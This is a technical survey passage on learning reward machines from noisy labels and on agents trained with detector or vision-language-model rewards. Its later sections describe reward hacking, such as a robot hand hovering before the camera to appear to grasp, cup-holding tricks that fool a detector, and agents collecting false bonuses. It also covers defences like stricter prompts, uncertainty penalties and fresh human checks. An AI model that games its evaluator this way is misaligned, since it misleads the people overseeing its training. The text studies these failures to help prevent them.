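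Memory matters less when the observation shows what the agent has already done. Parac and Ardon asked a vision-language model to estimate progress from single frames of the task "reach a triangle, then a circle". Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the frames. The correlation rose to 0.88 when they coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when they split the task at the triangle. Similarly, an open drawer stays visibly open. A robot arm with neither a machine nor a recurrent network opened both the drawer and the window in 73% of episodes, compared with 98% for the agent with a machine.

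A recurrent policy is worth trying for a single short task if true rewards are available, random exploration sometimes succeeds, and the important events are recent or still visible. Training must backpropagate through at least as many steps as the agent needs to remember. For longer tasks, or for many tasks with the same propositions, using the machine means the network does not have to learn the order of the steps from rare successes.

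## Learning the reward machine from noisy records

Most of the agents in the previous section used a hand-written reward machine. When nobody can write one, an agent may be able to learn it from records of its own episodes. This is a well-understood search problem when the labels are exact. If they are noisy, there may be no machine that fits the records, so the learner has to correct the labels or accept a machine that doesn't fit every record.

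### Learning from exact records

A *trace* pairs the sequence of labels in an episode with the sequence of rewards. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents JIRP, an algorithm that trains a policy with a provisional reward machine. When the machine predicts a wrong reward, JIRP stores the episode's trace as a counterexample and searches for the smallest machine that reproduces every stored trace exactly.

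Suppose the agent is learning the Coffee task without decorations and starts with a one-state machine that always gives zero reward. Its first successful delivery contradicts this machine. The smallest machine that fits this delivery still has one state and gives a reward of 1 for {office}. The agent then walks straight to the office and gets no reward. No one-state machine can give both 1 and 0 for {office}, so the search tries two-state machines and can find one in which {coffee} changes the state. Other two-state machines may also fit, but later counterexamples can rule them out.

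To run this search, JIRP writes the question "does a machine with $k$ states fit every stored trace?" as a formula in propositional logic and passes it to a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy the formula. JIRP starts with $k = 1$ and adds a state whenever no machine fits. The problem is NP-complete, so finding a large machine can take a very long time.

JIRP infers the smallest machine that fits the traces, because a large one can fit them by memorizing them. With this requirement and long enough episodes, its policy converges to an optimal one. In a driving task with right-of-way rules, JIRP learned optimal policies within 100,000 steps, while two methods without a reward machine had earned almost no reward after two million.

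### What one wrong label does

Suppose the detector misses the coffee during a successful delivery. The trace then shows the agent reaching the office without coffee and receiving a reward of 1. If the agent has also walked to the office without coffee in the same number of steps and received 0, no machine fits both traces. If the two walks differ in length, a machine can fit both by counting steps, and the solver will add states to do so. The resulting machine reproduces the traces, but some of its states describe the detector's mistake instead of the task.

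The learner in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), known as ISA, is just as strict because it must find a machine that accepts every positive example and no negative one.

A lasting mistake about a single place can also make the search impossible. Verginis and colleagues show this with an office of ten cells, in which the agent has to take coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. The agent's estimated labels are all correct except for one false obstacle:

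| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | start | coffee | | false obstacle | |
| Lower row | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

From the coffee, the agent moves right to column 3. It can then reach the office through either the upper cell in column 4 or the lower cell in column 3:

| Route after column 3 | True labels | Estimated labels | Final reward |
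|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then down | {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 1 |
| Down, then right | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 0 |

The estimated labels are identical, but the rewards differ. A reward machine always gives the same output for the same labels, so no machine of any size can reproduce both rewards, and a solver that keeps adding states would never finish. (The published example uses a different losing route, whose labels match only after removing empty and repeated labels.)

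Some wrong labels are harmless. Verginis and colleagues also consider a task in which the agent may bring either coffee or water. If the detector mistakes the water for coffee, a reward machine that requires only coffee still predicts every reward correctly. An error therefore matters only when the task treats the confused propositions differently, as with the reasoning shortcuts described earlier.

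### Correcting the labels first

Verginis and colleagues extend JIRP so that the agent improves its labels while it learns. The agent keeps a probability for each proposition in each cell and counts the proposition as true if the probability is at least 0.5. JIRP then runs on the resulting labels.

The labels change as the agent gathers evidence, so an older trace may contain labels that the agent no longer believes. The algorithm therefore keeps two sets of probabilities. It updates one by Bayes' rule after every reading and holds the other fixed for learning the machine and the policy. After each episode, it measures the difference between the two sets using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a standard distance between probability distributions. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the algorithm copies the updated probabilities into the fixed set and discards the machine, the policy and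 all stored traces.

This test seems more sensitive than it needs to be. At the experiments' threshold of $10^{-5}$, a shift from 50% to 50.5% for one proposition in one cell triggers a restart. A shift from 90% to 99% also triggers one, although it changes no thresholded label. Restarting only when a label changes would avoid this waste, and storing the visited cells would let the agent relabel its old traces instead of deleting them. The waste was small in practice, because the agents averaged between one and seven such updates per run.

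The largest experiment used 75 floor plans of real houses, in which the agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. With label updates, the agent found a suitable machine in every house, and the median run needed 40,000 to 49,000 training steps, depending on the detector. With random labels and no updates, the search took so long in 12 houses that Verginis and colleagues left them out, and the median in the other 63 was about 190,000 steps.

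These agents knew their detectors' error rates, and the simulated readings followed those rates. In one OfficeWorld test, the detector was always wrong, but the agent knew this, reversed each reading, and learned as fast as with a perfect detector. An agent that believed such a detector was reliable would become more certain of the wrong labels with every reading. A cupboard that always looks like a coffee machine causes the same problem in a single cell, and one wrong cell can be enough to leave JIRP without a solution.

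Verginis and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to an optimal policy if all the thresholded labels eventually become correct. The proof also requires episodes of at least $2^{n+1}(m+1) - 1$ steps for $n$ cells and $m$ machine states. For the ten-cell office and a four-state machine, that is 10,239 steps. For the 108 cells of OfficeWorld, it is about $3 \times 10^{33}$ steps, but the experiments used at most 2,000, so the evidence that the method works on realistic maps is experimental. The size of the machine is also a limit, since machines with more than seven states took unreasonably long to infer.

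### Learning from records that stay noisy

Correcting the labels works only if the agent can recognize a place it has visited before, which is difficult in continuous environments. Parać and colleagues instead leave the labels uncertain and let the learner ignore some of its examples. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of their method, Prob-IRM. That version stored the policy in a table, so it worked only in grid worlds. The 2026 version uses neural networks and also handles continuous environments.

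Prob-IRM makes four main assumptions:

- The agent knows which propositions exist and has a probability for each of them at every step.
- The probability of a proposition depends only on the current reading of its own detector.
- The agent knows for certain when the environment ends an episode and whether the agent succeeded.
- Success pays 1, failure pays −1 and everything else pays 0.

**Sampling possible traces.** The program samples ten ordinary traces from each noisy one, setting each proposition at each step to true with its recorded probability. If the coffee detector fired once, with a probability of 0.8, about eight of the ten samples contain coffee. The program then deletes empty labels and immediate repetitions, so a long walk may become "coffee, office". It marks each sample as a success, a failure or unfinished, according to how the episode ended. It also cuts successful and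 failed traces short to create more unfinished examples.

**Weighting the samples.** Each distinct trace carries a penalty, which the learner pays if its machine gets that trace wrong:

$$\text{penalty} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n_c}\left(k + 0.25\,k'\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the trace was sampled, and $n_c$ is the number of examples with the same outcome. Dividing by $n_c$ matters because an untrained agent breaks decorations much more often than it delivers coffee. Without this correction, the first machine learned only to avoid decorations.

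The count $k'$ comes from traces that the program generates from the previous machine. A trained policy tends to repeat one good route, so examples of other routes and of failures become rare. A learner that must fit every stored trace would still have to account for these rare examples, but Prob-IRM could discard them as noise. For the Coffee machine, the generated traces are "coffee, office", labelled as a success, and "coffee" and "office", each labelled as unfinished. In the hardest WaterWorld task, adding such traces made learning much faster. Generated traces could also prolong a mistake in the old machine, which is a reason to give them a lower weight.

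**Searching for a machine.** *Inductive logic programming* looks for logical rules that explain a set of examples. Parac and colleagues use a system called ILASP. Its background rules specify how a reward machine runs: start in $u_0$, follow any transition whose condition holds, and accept the trace if the last label leads to $u_A$. ILASP chooses the transitions and their conditions so as to minimize

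$$\text{score} = \text{size of the machine} + \text{penalties of the traces it gets wrong}.$$

Suppose the penalties add up to 3,200, the default total, and half go to successes and half to unfinished traces:

| Sampled trace | Outcome | Share of that outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | success | 80% | 1,280 |
| office | success | 20% | 320 |
| coffee | unfinished | 50% | 800 |
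| office | unfinished | 50% | 800 |

The trace "office" appears with both outcomes, so a learner like ISA would find no solution. ILASP can compare the costs. If each transition adds 2 to the size and each condition adds 1, three candidate machines score as follows:

| Machine | Size | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finishes | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Finishes at the office | 3 | 800 | 803 |
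| Finishes at the office after coffee | 6 | 320 | 326 |

The correct machine scores best even though it gets a fifth of the sampled successes wrong. If the penalties added up to only 15, the machine that ignores coffee would have the better score, 6.75 against 7.5, where lower is better. In a task that required both coffee and mail, penalty totals of 100 and 200 did produce machines too simple to solve it reliably.

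JIRP's strategy of starting with one state and adding more would not work here. ILASP can always find some one-state machine by incurring enough penalties, so the search would stop too early. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start.

### When to learn a new machine

With exact labels, a single wrong prediction shows that the machine is wrong. With noisy labels, the detector could be at fault, so Prob-IRM looks at the average over many episodes. It tracks the belief over machine states and records an error at the end of each episode:

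$$\text{error} = -\ln(\text{belief in the outcome that really occurred}).$$

For instance, if the agent completes a delivery after a single detection by the 99% coffee detector and recognizes the office perfectly, the belief in success is 0.65 and the error is 0.43. A belief of 0.1 would give an error of 2.3. When the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6, the program searches for a new machine. If the new machine has a better score, the program replaces the old one and restarts the policy. After each search, it waits for a minimum number of episodes before considering another.

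Thresholds from 0 to 2 gave similar results in the coffee-and-mail task, mainly because the score comparison blocks useless changes.

The method relies heavily on the end-of-episode signal being certain, because that signal determines both the outcome attached to each trace and the error that triggers a new search. A human supervisor may provide such a signal, but with an automatic judge like Guardian, most "success" verdicts would be false early in training, as calculated earlier. Prob-IRM would record those failed attempts as successes at full weight. Sampling the outcome as well as the labels might help, but Parac and colleagues did not test this.

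### Results in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with three other agents. One had a correct hand-written reward machine and the same noisy labels. Another used ISA, which treats each detection as correct. The third, Recurrent PPO, had a memory but no reward machine. They ran each OfficeWorld task on five sets of ten random maps and each WaterWorld task with five random seeds, at sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

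| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matches the hand-written machine at all levels | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Matches it at all levels | Good at 1.0, even worse than in Coffee with noise | Fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, less reliable at 0.8 | Good at 1.0, does not converge with noise | Fails |
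| Red, green, blue in order | Close to the hand-written machine at all levels | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Learns much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches it at all levels | Worse with noise | Slower, but succeeds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at all levels | Fails even at 1.0 | Makes no progress |

The comparison with ISA is the most informative, because both methods use ILASP to learn a machine. ISA's collapse under noise supports the use of weighted examples. ISA also failed at 1.0 in the four-colour task, but that was because the program added many conflicting traces at once and the search ran out of time.

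Prob-IRM usually took longer to learn than the agent with the hand-written machine, especially with more noise. At 0.8, its weaker average on A, B, C, D came from one particularly difficult set of maps.

These noise levels are milder than they sound, because even a very accurate coffee detector gives a confidence of only 0.8, and the detectors for later items made no errors. The results show that an agent can learn a machine when a fifth of its coffee detections are false, but they do not show that it can when a fifth of all readings are wrong.

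### Harder noise and longer tasks

With the trained linear classifiers described earlier, Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent with the hand-written reward machine, and that agent's policy was mediocre. So in this test, poor perception hurt performance more than not knowing the task did, and a better method for learning reward machines could have improved the results very little.

When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written machine's direct transition from $u_0$ to $u_A$, which lets belief in success build up.

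Silent steps can't account for much of this build-up. At a confidence of 0.8, the probability that coffee and office are both present when neither sensor fires is about two in a billion per step, or one in a million over 500 steps. False detections matter far more, because a single false decoration detection moves 80% of the belief to $u_R$, enough to stop an episode under the hand-written machine. The learned machine may have reacted less strongly to single detections. A machine that describes the task perfectly is not always the best one to run on noisy labels.

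Longer tasks were a clear weakness. With sensors at 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order. Performance began to fall at four locations and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of error-free successes. If every location has a detection probability of 0.8, a sampled trace contains all of them with the following probability:

| Locations | Probability that a sample contains all of them |
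|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

Even with five locations, the complete sequence would be the most common sample, since each version missing one particular location has a probability of only 8%. The rarity of successes in longer tasks probably also contributed. An agent exploring at random seldom visits five locations in the right order, so ILASP has few successes to learn from.

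The search for a machine took a small share of the running time for easy tasks and a larger share for hard ones. The share was less than 0.01% in the Coffee task and less than 1% in the coffee-and-mail task. For A, B, C, D, it averaged 0.2% at a confidence of 1.0, 2% at 0.9 and 27% at 0.8, with a maximum of 75%. Noise produces more distinct traces, and ILASP has to raise its limit on the score step by step until it finds a solution.

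### Machines that fit every record and are still wrong

If the only way into the office is through the coffee room, every agent that reaches the office has already visited the coffee machine. A reward machine that requires only reaching the office therefore predicts every reward correctly. Both Prob-IRM and the exact learners choose it over the true one because it is smaller. Parac and colleagues call this *overgeneralisation*.

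The learned machine works well in that building, except that it gives no credit for fetching coffee. But if somebody adds a second door to the office, the machine rewards the agent for arriving without coffee. More episodes from the original building would not reveal the error, because none of them can include an office visit without coffee.

Noise can occasionally help. A false office detection before the agent reaches the coffee machine creates an unfinished trace that contains "office", which counts against the simpler machine. A more dependable remedy is to find label sequences that the machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, and add them as negative examples. Hasanbeig and colleagues did this in 2024 for sequences up to a chosen length. Parac and colleagues suggest adapting the idea, but note that a suitable length depends on the task.

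### Cyclic relearning

Weighted examples also remove the guarantee of finding a correct machine. When labels are exact, ISA provably finds one after finitely many steps, because each new machine must still explain every trace that earlier machines explained. Prob-IRM can learn a machine that no longer explains an earlier trace, and Parac and colleagues construct a case in which it switches between two wrong machines forever, even without noise.

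In the example, the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. The penalties always add up to 10, and each transition adds 6 to a machine's total. The machine that accepts both places therefore has a total of 12, while a machine that accepts only one has a total of 6 plus the penalty for ignoring the other.

| Stored traces | Penalties for A and B | Score, A only | Score, B only | Score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
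| 1 of A, 1 of B | 5 and 5 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 of A, 2 of B | 3 and 7 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 of A, 2 of B | 6 and 4 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 of A, 4 of B | 4 and 6 | 12 | 10 | 12 |

The agent starts with "A only" and changes its machine in each of the last three rows. It can never choose the correct machine, because both penalties would have to exceed 6 and they add up to only 10.

Endless switching between reward machines is unlikely in practice. Each switch requires more new traces as the stored traces accumulate, from seven for the tenth machine to about 500 million for the hundredth. Trained policies also tend to settle on one route.

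Frequency alone can't distinguish a rare but valid route from a detector error. If successes, failures and unfinished traces share the default total penalty of 3,200 equally, a route that appears in 1% of sampled successes has a penalty of about 11. That is enough to justify an extra transition, so ILASP can learn the route. A false trace that appears equally often has the same penalty, so ILASP may add a transition for it too if no other trace contradicts it. Raising the total preserves more rare routes but also more errors, and lowering it removes both.

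### Learning from demonstrations

Some learners use an expert's behaviour instead of the agent's own rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the SAT approach to unknown labels. It assumes a complete model of the environment and knowledge of how an optimal agent acts after every history up to a certain length. It searches for a labelling function and a machine that together produce that agent's policy. The agents of Dewidar and Umili learn both the labelling function and the machine from their own rewards, and generally did better than recurrent agents.

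In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) learn a temporal-logic formula from examples of good and bad behaviour in which some propositions may be recorded wrongly. They assume that each recorded trace differs from the true one in at most $k$ places, where a place is one proposition at one step. If the recorded trace is {a}, {b} and $k = 1$, the true trace is either the recorded one or one of the four made by changing $a$ or $b$ at either step. Their program searches for the shortest formula that correctly classifies at least one possible true trace for each recorded trace as good or bad, though the formula may fail on a set share of the recorded traces.

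This method treats every version of a trace within the limit as equally good, whereas Prob-IRM's samples reflect how likely each version is. The method suits a designer who can bound the number of errors but doesn't know the error rates. However, the number of versions grows quickly. A trace with five steps and three propositions has 16 versions for $k = 1$ and 121 for $k = 2$.

Fahim and colleagues compared the method with an earlier learner that tolerates wrongly classified traces but not wrong labels. The method's formulas were usually closer to the true ones, but they did not match exactly in any of the ten tests. On a simulated air-conditioning system, its searches took 6.5 to 73 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 2.3 seconds for a version of the earlier learner that was also given the propositions the formula had to contain.

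The true rule for that system was "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". In three of the four tests, the method learned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This describes a regularity in the demonstrations, but it reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature. An agent rewarded for satisfying the learned formula could earn full reward by never turning the air conditioning on.

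## When the detector's output is the reward

When nobody can supply true rewards and the detector's output is used instead, training steers the agent towards the detector's mistakes, as with the brown cupboard. A detector that does well on recorded attempts can therefore still provide a bad reward, because the agent stops behaving as it did in the recordings.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. In a test on recorded attempts, its detector rejects 10% of the successes and accepts 5% of the failures (these are *false positives*). Method A is to place the cup carefully, which works 80% of the time. Method B is to hold the cup in front of the shelf, so that in the camera image it seems to stand there. The cup ends up on the shelf only 10% of the time, but the detector accepts 90% of the failures. The average rewards are

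$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73, \qquad \text{B: } 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.90.$$

An agent that maximizes this reward prefers method B. Getting better at placing cups would not change that, because even a robot that always succeeded would average only 0.90. Improving also would not raise the reward of an agent that has settled on method B. The detector accepts 90% of its attempts whether they succeed or fail, so the reward carries no information about where the cup is.

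The original test could hardly have revealed this, because if 5 of the 1,000 failures in the test set had used method B, the measured false positive rate would have been about 5.4% instead of 5%. Correcting the rewards for the measured error rates would not help, because those rates don't apply to method B.

### Training on self-generated rewards

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues built an agent that works entirely this way. Once its classifier has been trained on the labelled episodes, a user can give the agent any reward machine over the same propositions, and the agent learns a policy without any true rewards or further true labels.

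For the progress rewards, the agent uses the same recordings to learn two values for each proposition, one for how soon it could make the proposition true and one for how soon it could make it false. To estimate the value of a combination, it takes the lowest value for "and" and the highest for "or". If the value is 0.9 for reaching something red and 0.6 for reaching a triangle, the estimate for a red triangle is 0.6. With five propositions, ten learned values are enough for any machine. The estimate for "and" tends to be too high, for example when the nearest red object is a circle and the nearest triangle is green.

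These estimates serve as a potential for reward shaping, which normally leaves the best policy unchanged. However, Li and colleagues left out the discount factor because training went much better without it. As a result, an agent that moves to an overestimated state and stays there keeps the whole bonus, whereas the standard formula would gradually cancel it. Errors in the estimates can therefore change the agent's objective.

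The GeoGrid recordings were 5,000 episodes of random movement. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, and its recordings were 350 episodes in which the researchers steered the arm themselves, handling at most one box per episode. The comparison here is with the recurrent agent mentioned earlier, which learned its reward function directly from the same recordings. The table gives true returns, which neither agent saw:

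| Task | Best recorded episode | Classifier and reward machine | Direct reward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Logic | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Hold up the red box for as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

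The agent with the classifier also outperformed the recordings at picking up all three boxes in order, which no recorded episode achieved.

Li and colleagues also compared each agent's self-assessed reward with its true reward during training. In GeoGrid, the classifier's rewards were nearly perfect. On every task in both environments, the agent's true performance rose as its self-assessed performance did. In DrawerWorld, the agent with direct reward prediction collected large predicted rewards but almost no true ones.

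The classifier probably held up better because it had to recognize only simple facts, such as "the left drawer is open", which the recordings showed many times. The reward predictor had to recognize whole tasks, which were seldom or never completed in the recordings. The inputs also gave the agent little to exploit. In GeoGrid they list the colour and shape in each cell, and in DrawerWorld the positions of the gripper and the objects, so the robot could not block a camera or find a misleading angle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with wrong labels could lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

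### Agents that learned to fool the judge

In an early case from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on human judges' choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

VLMs make similar mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg, with a VLM's verdict as the only reward. In five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

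They also measured the VLM's errors on a task where the robot has to move a can. They took three successful demonstrations and cut a clip ending at each step, so most clips showed an unfinished task. The VLM accepted every clip of a finished task and 26.1% of the unfinished ones. If those errors were spread evenly over all failures, the average reward for success would still be almost four times that for failure. But the VLM often accepted an attempt as soon as the robot picked up the can, so a robot that lifts the can and stops could get nearly the full reward.

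False positives can do harm even when the agent also receives true rewards. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave agents in three game environments the game's own rare rewards, plus a bonus whenever a VLM-based model judged that they had followed an instruction. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected bonuses for falling off cliffs. On average, agents with VLM bonuses scored 27% to 49% lower than an agent with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent with no bonus scored 28% lower than that same agent, so most of the VLM bonuses led to lower scores than giving no bonus.

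Huang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of error using artificial rewards with known faults. Removing the reward from some goals did less harm than adding small rewards in places that weren't goals. This makes sense because an agent that misses a reward can earn it next time, while a false reward gives it something easier to do. The comparison was not quite even, though, because a given percentage of the map contains many more places than the same percentage of the goals. They also note that rewards were extremely rare in their tasks, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

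Agents trained on a detector's output do not always exploit its errors. *FuRL* (2024) describes VLM rewards as "fuzzy", meaning that they capture the rough sense of a task but get some details wrong. These errors matter only if the agent can find one that increases its reward. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on a VLM's reward also earned more true reward. A gap between the two remained, but the true reward did not fall as the VLM's reward rose. The agents might still have found an exploit if they had trained beyond the budget used in those experiments.

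The agent's behaviour also affects the detector's accuracy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, tested a VLM on images of a robot closing a tap. When the arm was close to its position in expert recordings, the VLM classified every image correctly. When the arm was far from that position, the VLM recognized 80% of failures but only 20% of successes. It labelled 20% of images "success" whether the robot had succeeded or failed, so its output carried no information about the outcome. A policy trained from scratch spends much of its time in such positions.

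### The corrupted reward channel

Perhaps an agent could avoid these traps if it knew that some of its rewards might be false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this question mathematically. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

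where $C_s$ is a fixed *corruption function*. For a cupboard that always sets off the coffee detector, the true reward might be 0 and the observed reward 1.

If the corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in every case. For any world, there is a second one where the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true returns in the two worlds over $t$ steps add up to $t$, so a higher return in one means a lower return in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with the best policy, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

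Designers usually know more than this, so Everitt and colleagues added three helpful assumptions:

- At most $q$ states are corrupt, and the designer may have made some states completely safe.
- The agent can reach every state and stay there.
- High true rewards are common. For example, at least half of the states outside the safe set have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even then, if at least two of the $n$ states outside the safe set may be corrupt, the average regret per step can be as high as $1 - 1/n$. With $n = 10$, the agent could miss 0.9 of a possible 1 in reward per step. This is true both of an agent that maximizes the observed reward and of one that uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward. The Bayesian agent fails because it learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so observations from other states can't reveal that the reward is false. The theorem proves that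 such worlds exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

The result changes if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can then find all the true rewards if it can observe each one from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. For example, if at most one state gives corrupt readings ($q = 1$), three states are enough, because at least two of the three readings are correct.

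This guarantee assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is looking at. Steam that fogs the lens near the kettle fits the assumption, but a cupboard that looks like a coffee machine does not, because the classifier may mistake it for one from every position. A person evaluating the robot's behaviour back in the laboratory provides the safe state, because the designer has checked that nothing corrupts the evaluation there.

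Without such extra information, an agent can limit the damage by optimizing less hard. *Quantilisation* means picking at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the best one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 0.06.$$

This bound requires high rewards to be common, which they rarely are in tasks with a single goal. In a kitchen with one coffee machine and one cupboard that looks like the machine, the agent would choose the cupboard half the time.

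### Making the detector stricter

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false positives by changing the instruction that they gave to the VLM. A second VLM proposes a new wording, and the program keeps it if the verdicts on the demonstration clips improve according to

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}.$$

For the can task, this reduced false positives from 26.1% to 0, but the VLM then accepted only 68.8% of the successes. Successes have so little weight in the score that this instruction scores 1.007, while one that rejects everything scores 1.000. Once a search finds an instruction that rejects everything, it rarely finds a better one, so the researchers ran the search ten times per task and kept the best result.

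Agents with the new instructions did better on most tasks, with success rates up to 40% higher. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the agent did about as well as one with true rewards. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

The can task shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. Before the change, the VLM accepted finished attempts 73.9 percentage points more often than unfinished ones. Afterwards the difference was 68.8 points, so on average the reward distinguished success from failure slightly less well. The policy improved anyway, presumably because it no longer got an easy reward for lifting the can.

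The false positive rate of zero comes from the same clips that the program used to choose the instruction, and all of them show parts of successful demonstrations. They contain no dropped cans or attempts to block the camera, so the rate during training could be higher.

Raising the cut-off is a simpler way to make a detector stricter. In *VLAW* (2026), an attempt counts as a success only if the VLM assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold substantially reduced false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts.

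Huang and colleagues combined a cut-off with a reward that shrinks as the detector fires more often. The agent receives the reward once per instruction, and its size is 1 minus the share of steps on which the detector fired under the previous policy. If the detector fired for "climbing the ladder" on 30% of steps, the next reward for that instruction is 0.7. The reward for an exploit therefore falls as the agent uses it more, but so does the reward for a real success that happens often. With one of their VLM-based models, this method tripled the score in a navigation environment, from 12.4 to 37.5, but lowered it from 9.40 to 7.95 in a Minecraft-like game.

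Liu and colleagues instead ask the VLM only about situations in which it is likely to be right. At the start of each episode, a video model generates a clip of the task going well. If no frame of the real episode is similar enough to the end of that clip, the success reward is 0. Otherwise the VLM judges the closest frame, with images of the starting position and of a successful result for comparison. On the tap task, the VLM was right 100% of the time with these comparison images and 42% without them.

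Agents trained with this method outperformed those trained with five other VLM-based rewards on all 12 simulated tasks. The method also gives the agent new ways to exploit the reward. The agent is rewarded separately for resembling the generated video, so a misleading resemblance can earn reward even if the VLM rejects the attempt. And because each episode is judged by its best frame, the robot needs to look successful for only a moment.

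### Penalties for uncertainty

Comparing several models trained from different starting points, as suggested earlier for learned groundings, can also expose unreliable rewards. If the members of such an *ensemble* disagree about a situation, the designer can reduce the reward there. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes choosing actions by the score

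$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the ensemble's value estimates for an action, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of several people's ratings. With the experiments' settings, $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the score is $\mu/(1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h)$.

The same formula can apply to detectors. Suppose five coffee detectors give a blurred image probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Their average is 0.66 and their standard deviation is 0.33, so the score falls to about 0.50. If all five give a brown cupboard 0.9, its score stays at 0.9, the same as for a real coffee machine. Detectors trained on the same labelled images are likely to share such mistakes, so the penalty works better against errors in unfamiliar situations than against convincing lookalikes.

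Singha tested the method mainly in grid worlds with a goal worth 10 and traps that pay 4 but count against the agent's true return. On the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 4,290 times for a standard agent, a reduction of 93.6%. On a smaller grid, Singha removed parts of the method and counted trap visits:

| Source of uncertainty | Measured but not used to reduce the score | Used to reduce the score |
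|---|---|---|
| Value estimates only | 14.8 | 4 |
| Ratings only | | 9 |
| Both | 13.5 | 0 |

The standard agent made 16.2 visits, so measuring uncertainty helped little unless the agent also acted on it.

These results depend heavily on how Singha simulated the ratings. One of the three artificial raters had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so disagreement between the raters helped mark where the traps were. The method assumes that uncertainty is high wherever the reward is wrong, and Singha built that assumption into the experiment. Singha also did not test errors in perception, such as noisy camera images.

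The agent visited fewer traps, but it may not have done the task. On the smaller grid, its true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a limit of 40 steps, an agent that never reaches the goal earns −4.0. Yet the agent's observed return was 9.1, which would fit an agent that reaches the goal in about ten steps. The two returns are hard to reconcile if the agent avoids the traps. The published difference between them is 3.2, but it should be 13.1.

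### Fresh labels and independent evidence

A designer can catch an exploit like method B by checking a few of the attempts that the detector has just accepted. With method A, 98.6% of accepted attempts are real successes (0.72/0.73), compared with only 10% with method B. If a person checks five accepted attempts, the chance of finding at least one false success is about 7% with method A and over 99.99% with method B. Five labels on the agent's current behaviour are therefore more useful here than thousands of labels on old recordings.

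The checks have to continue during training, because an agent that can no longer use one error may find another. Christiano and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when people gave all their judgements at the start of training. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

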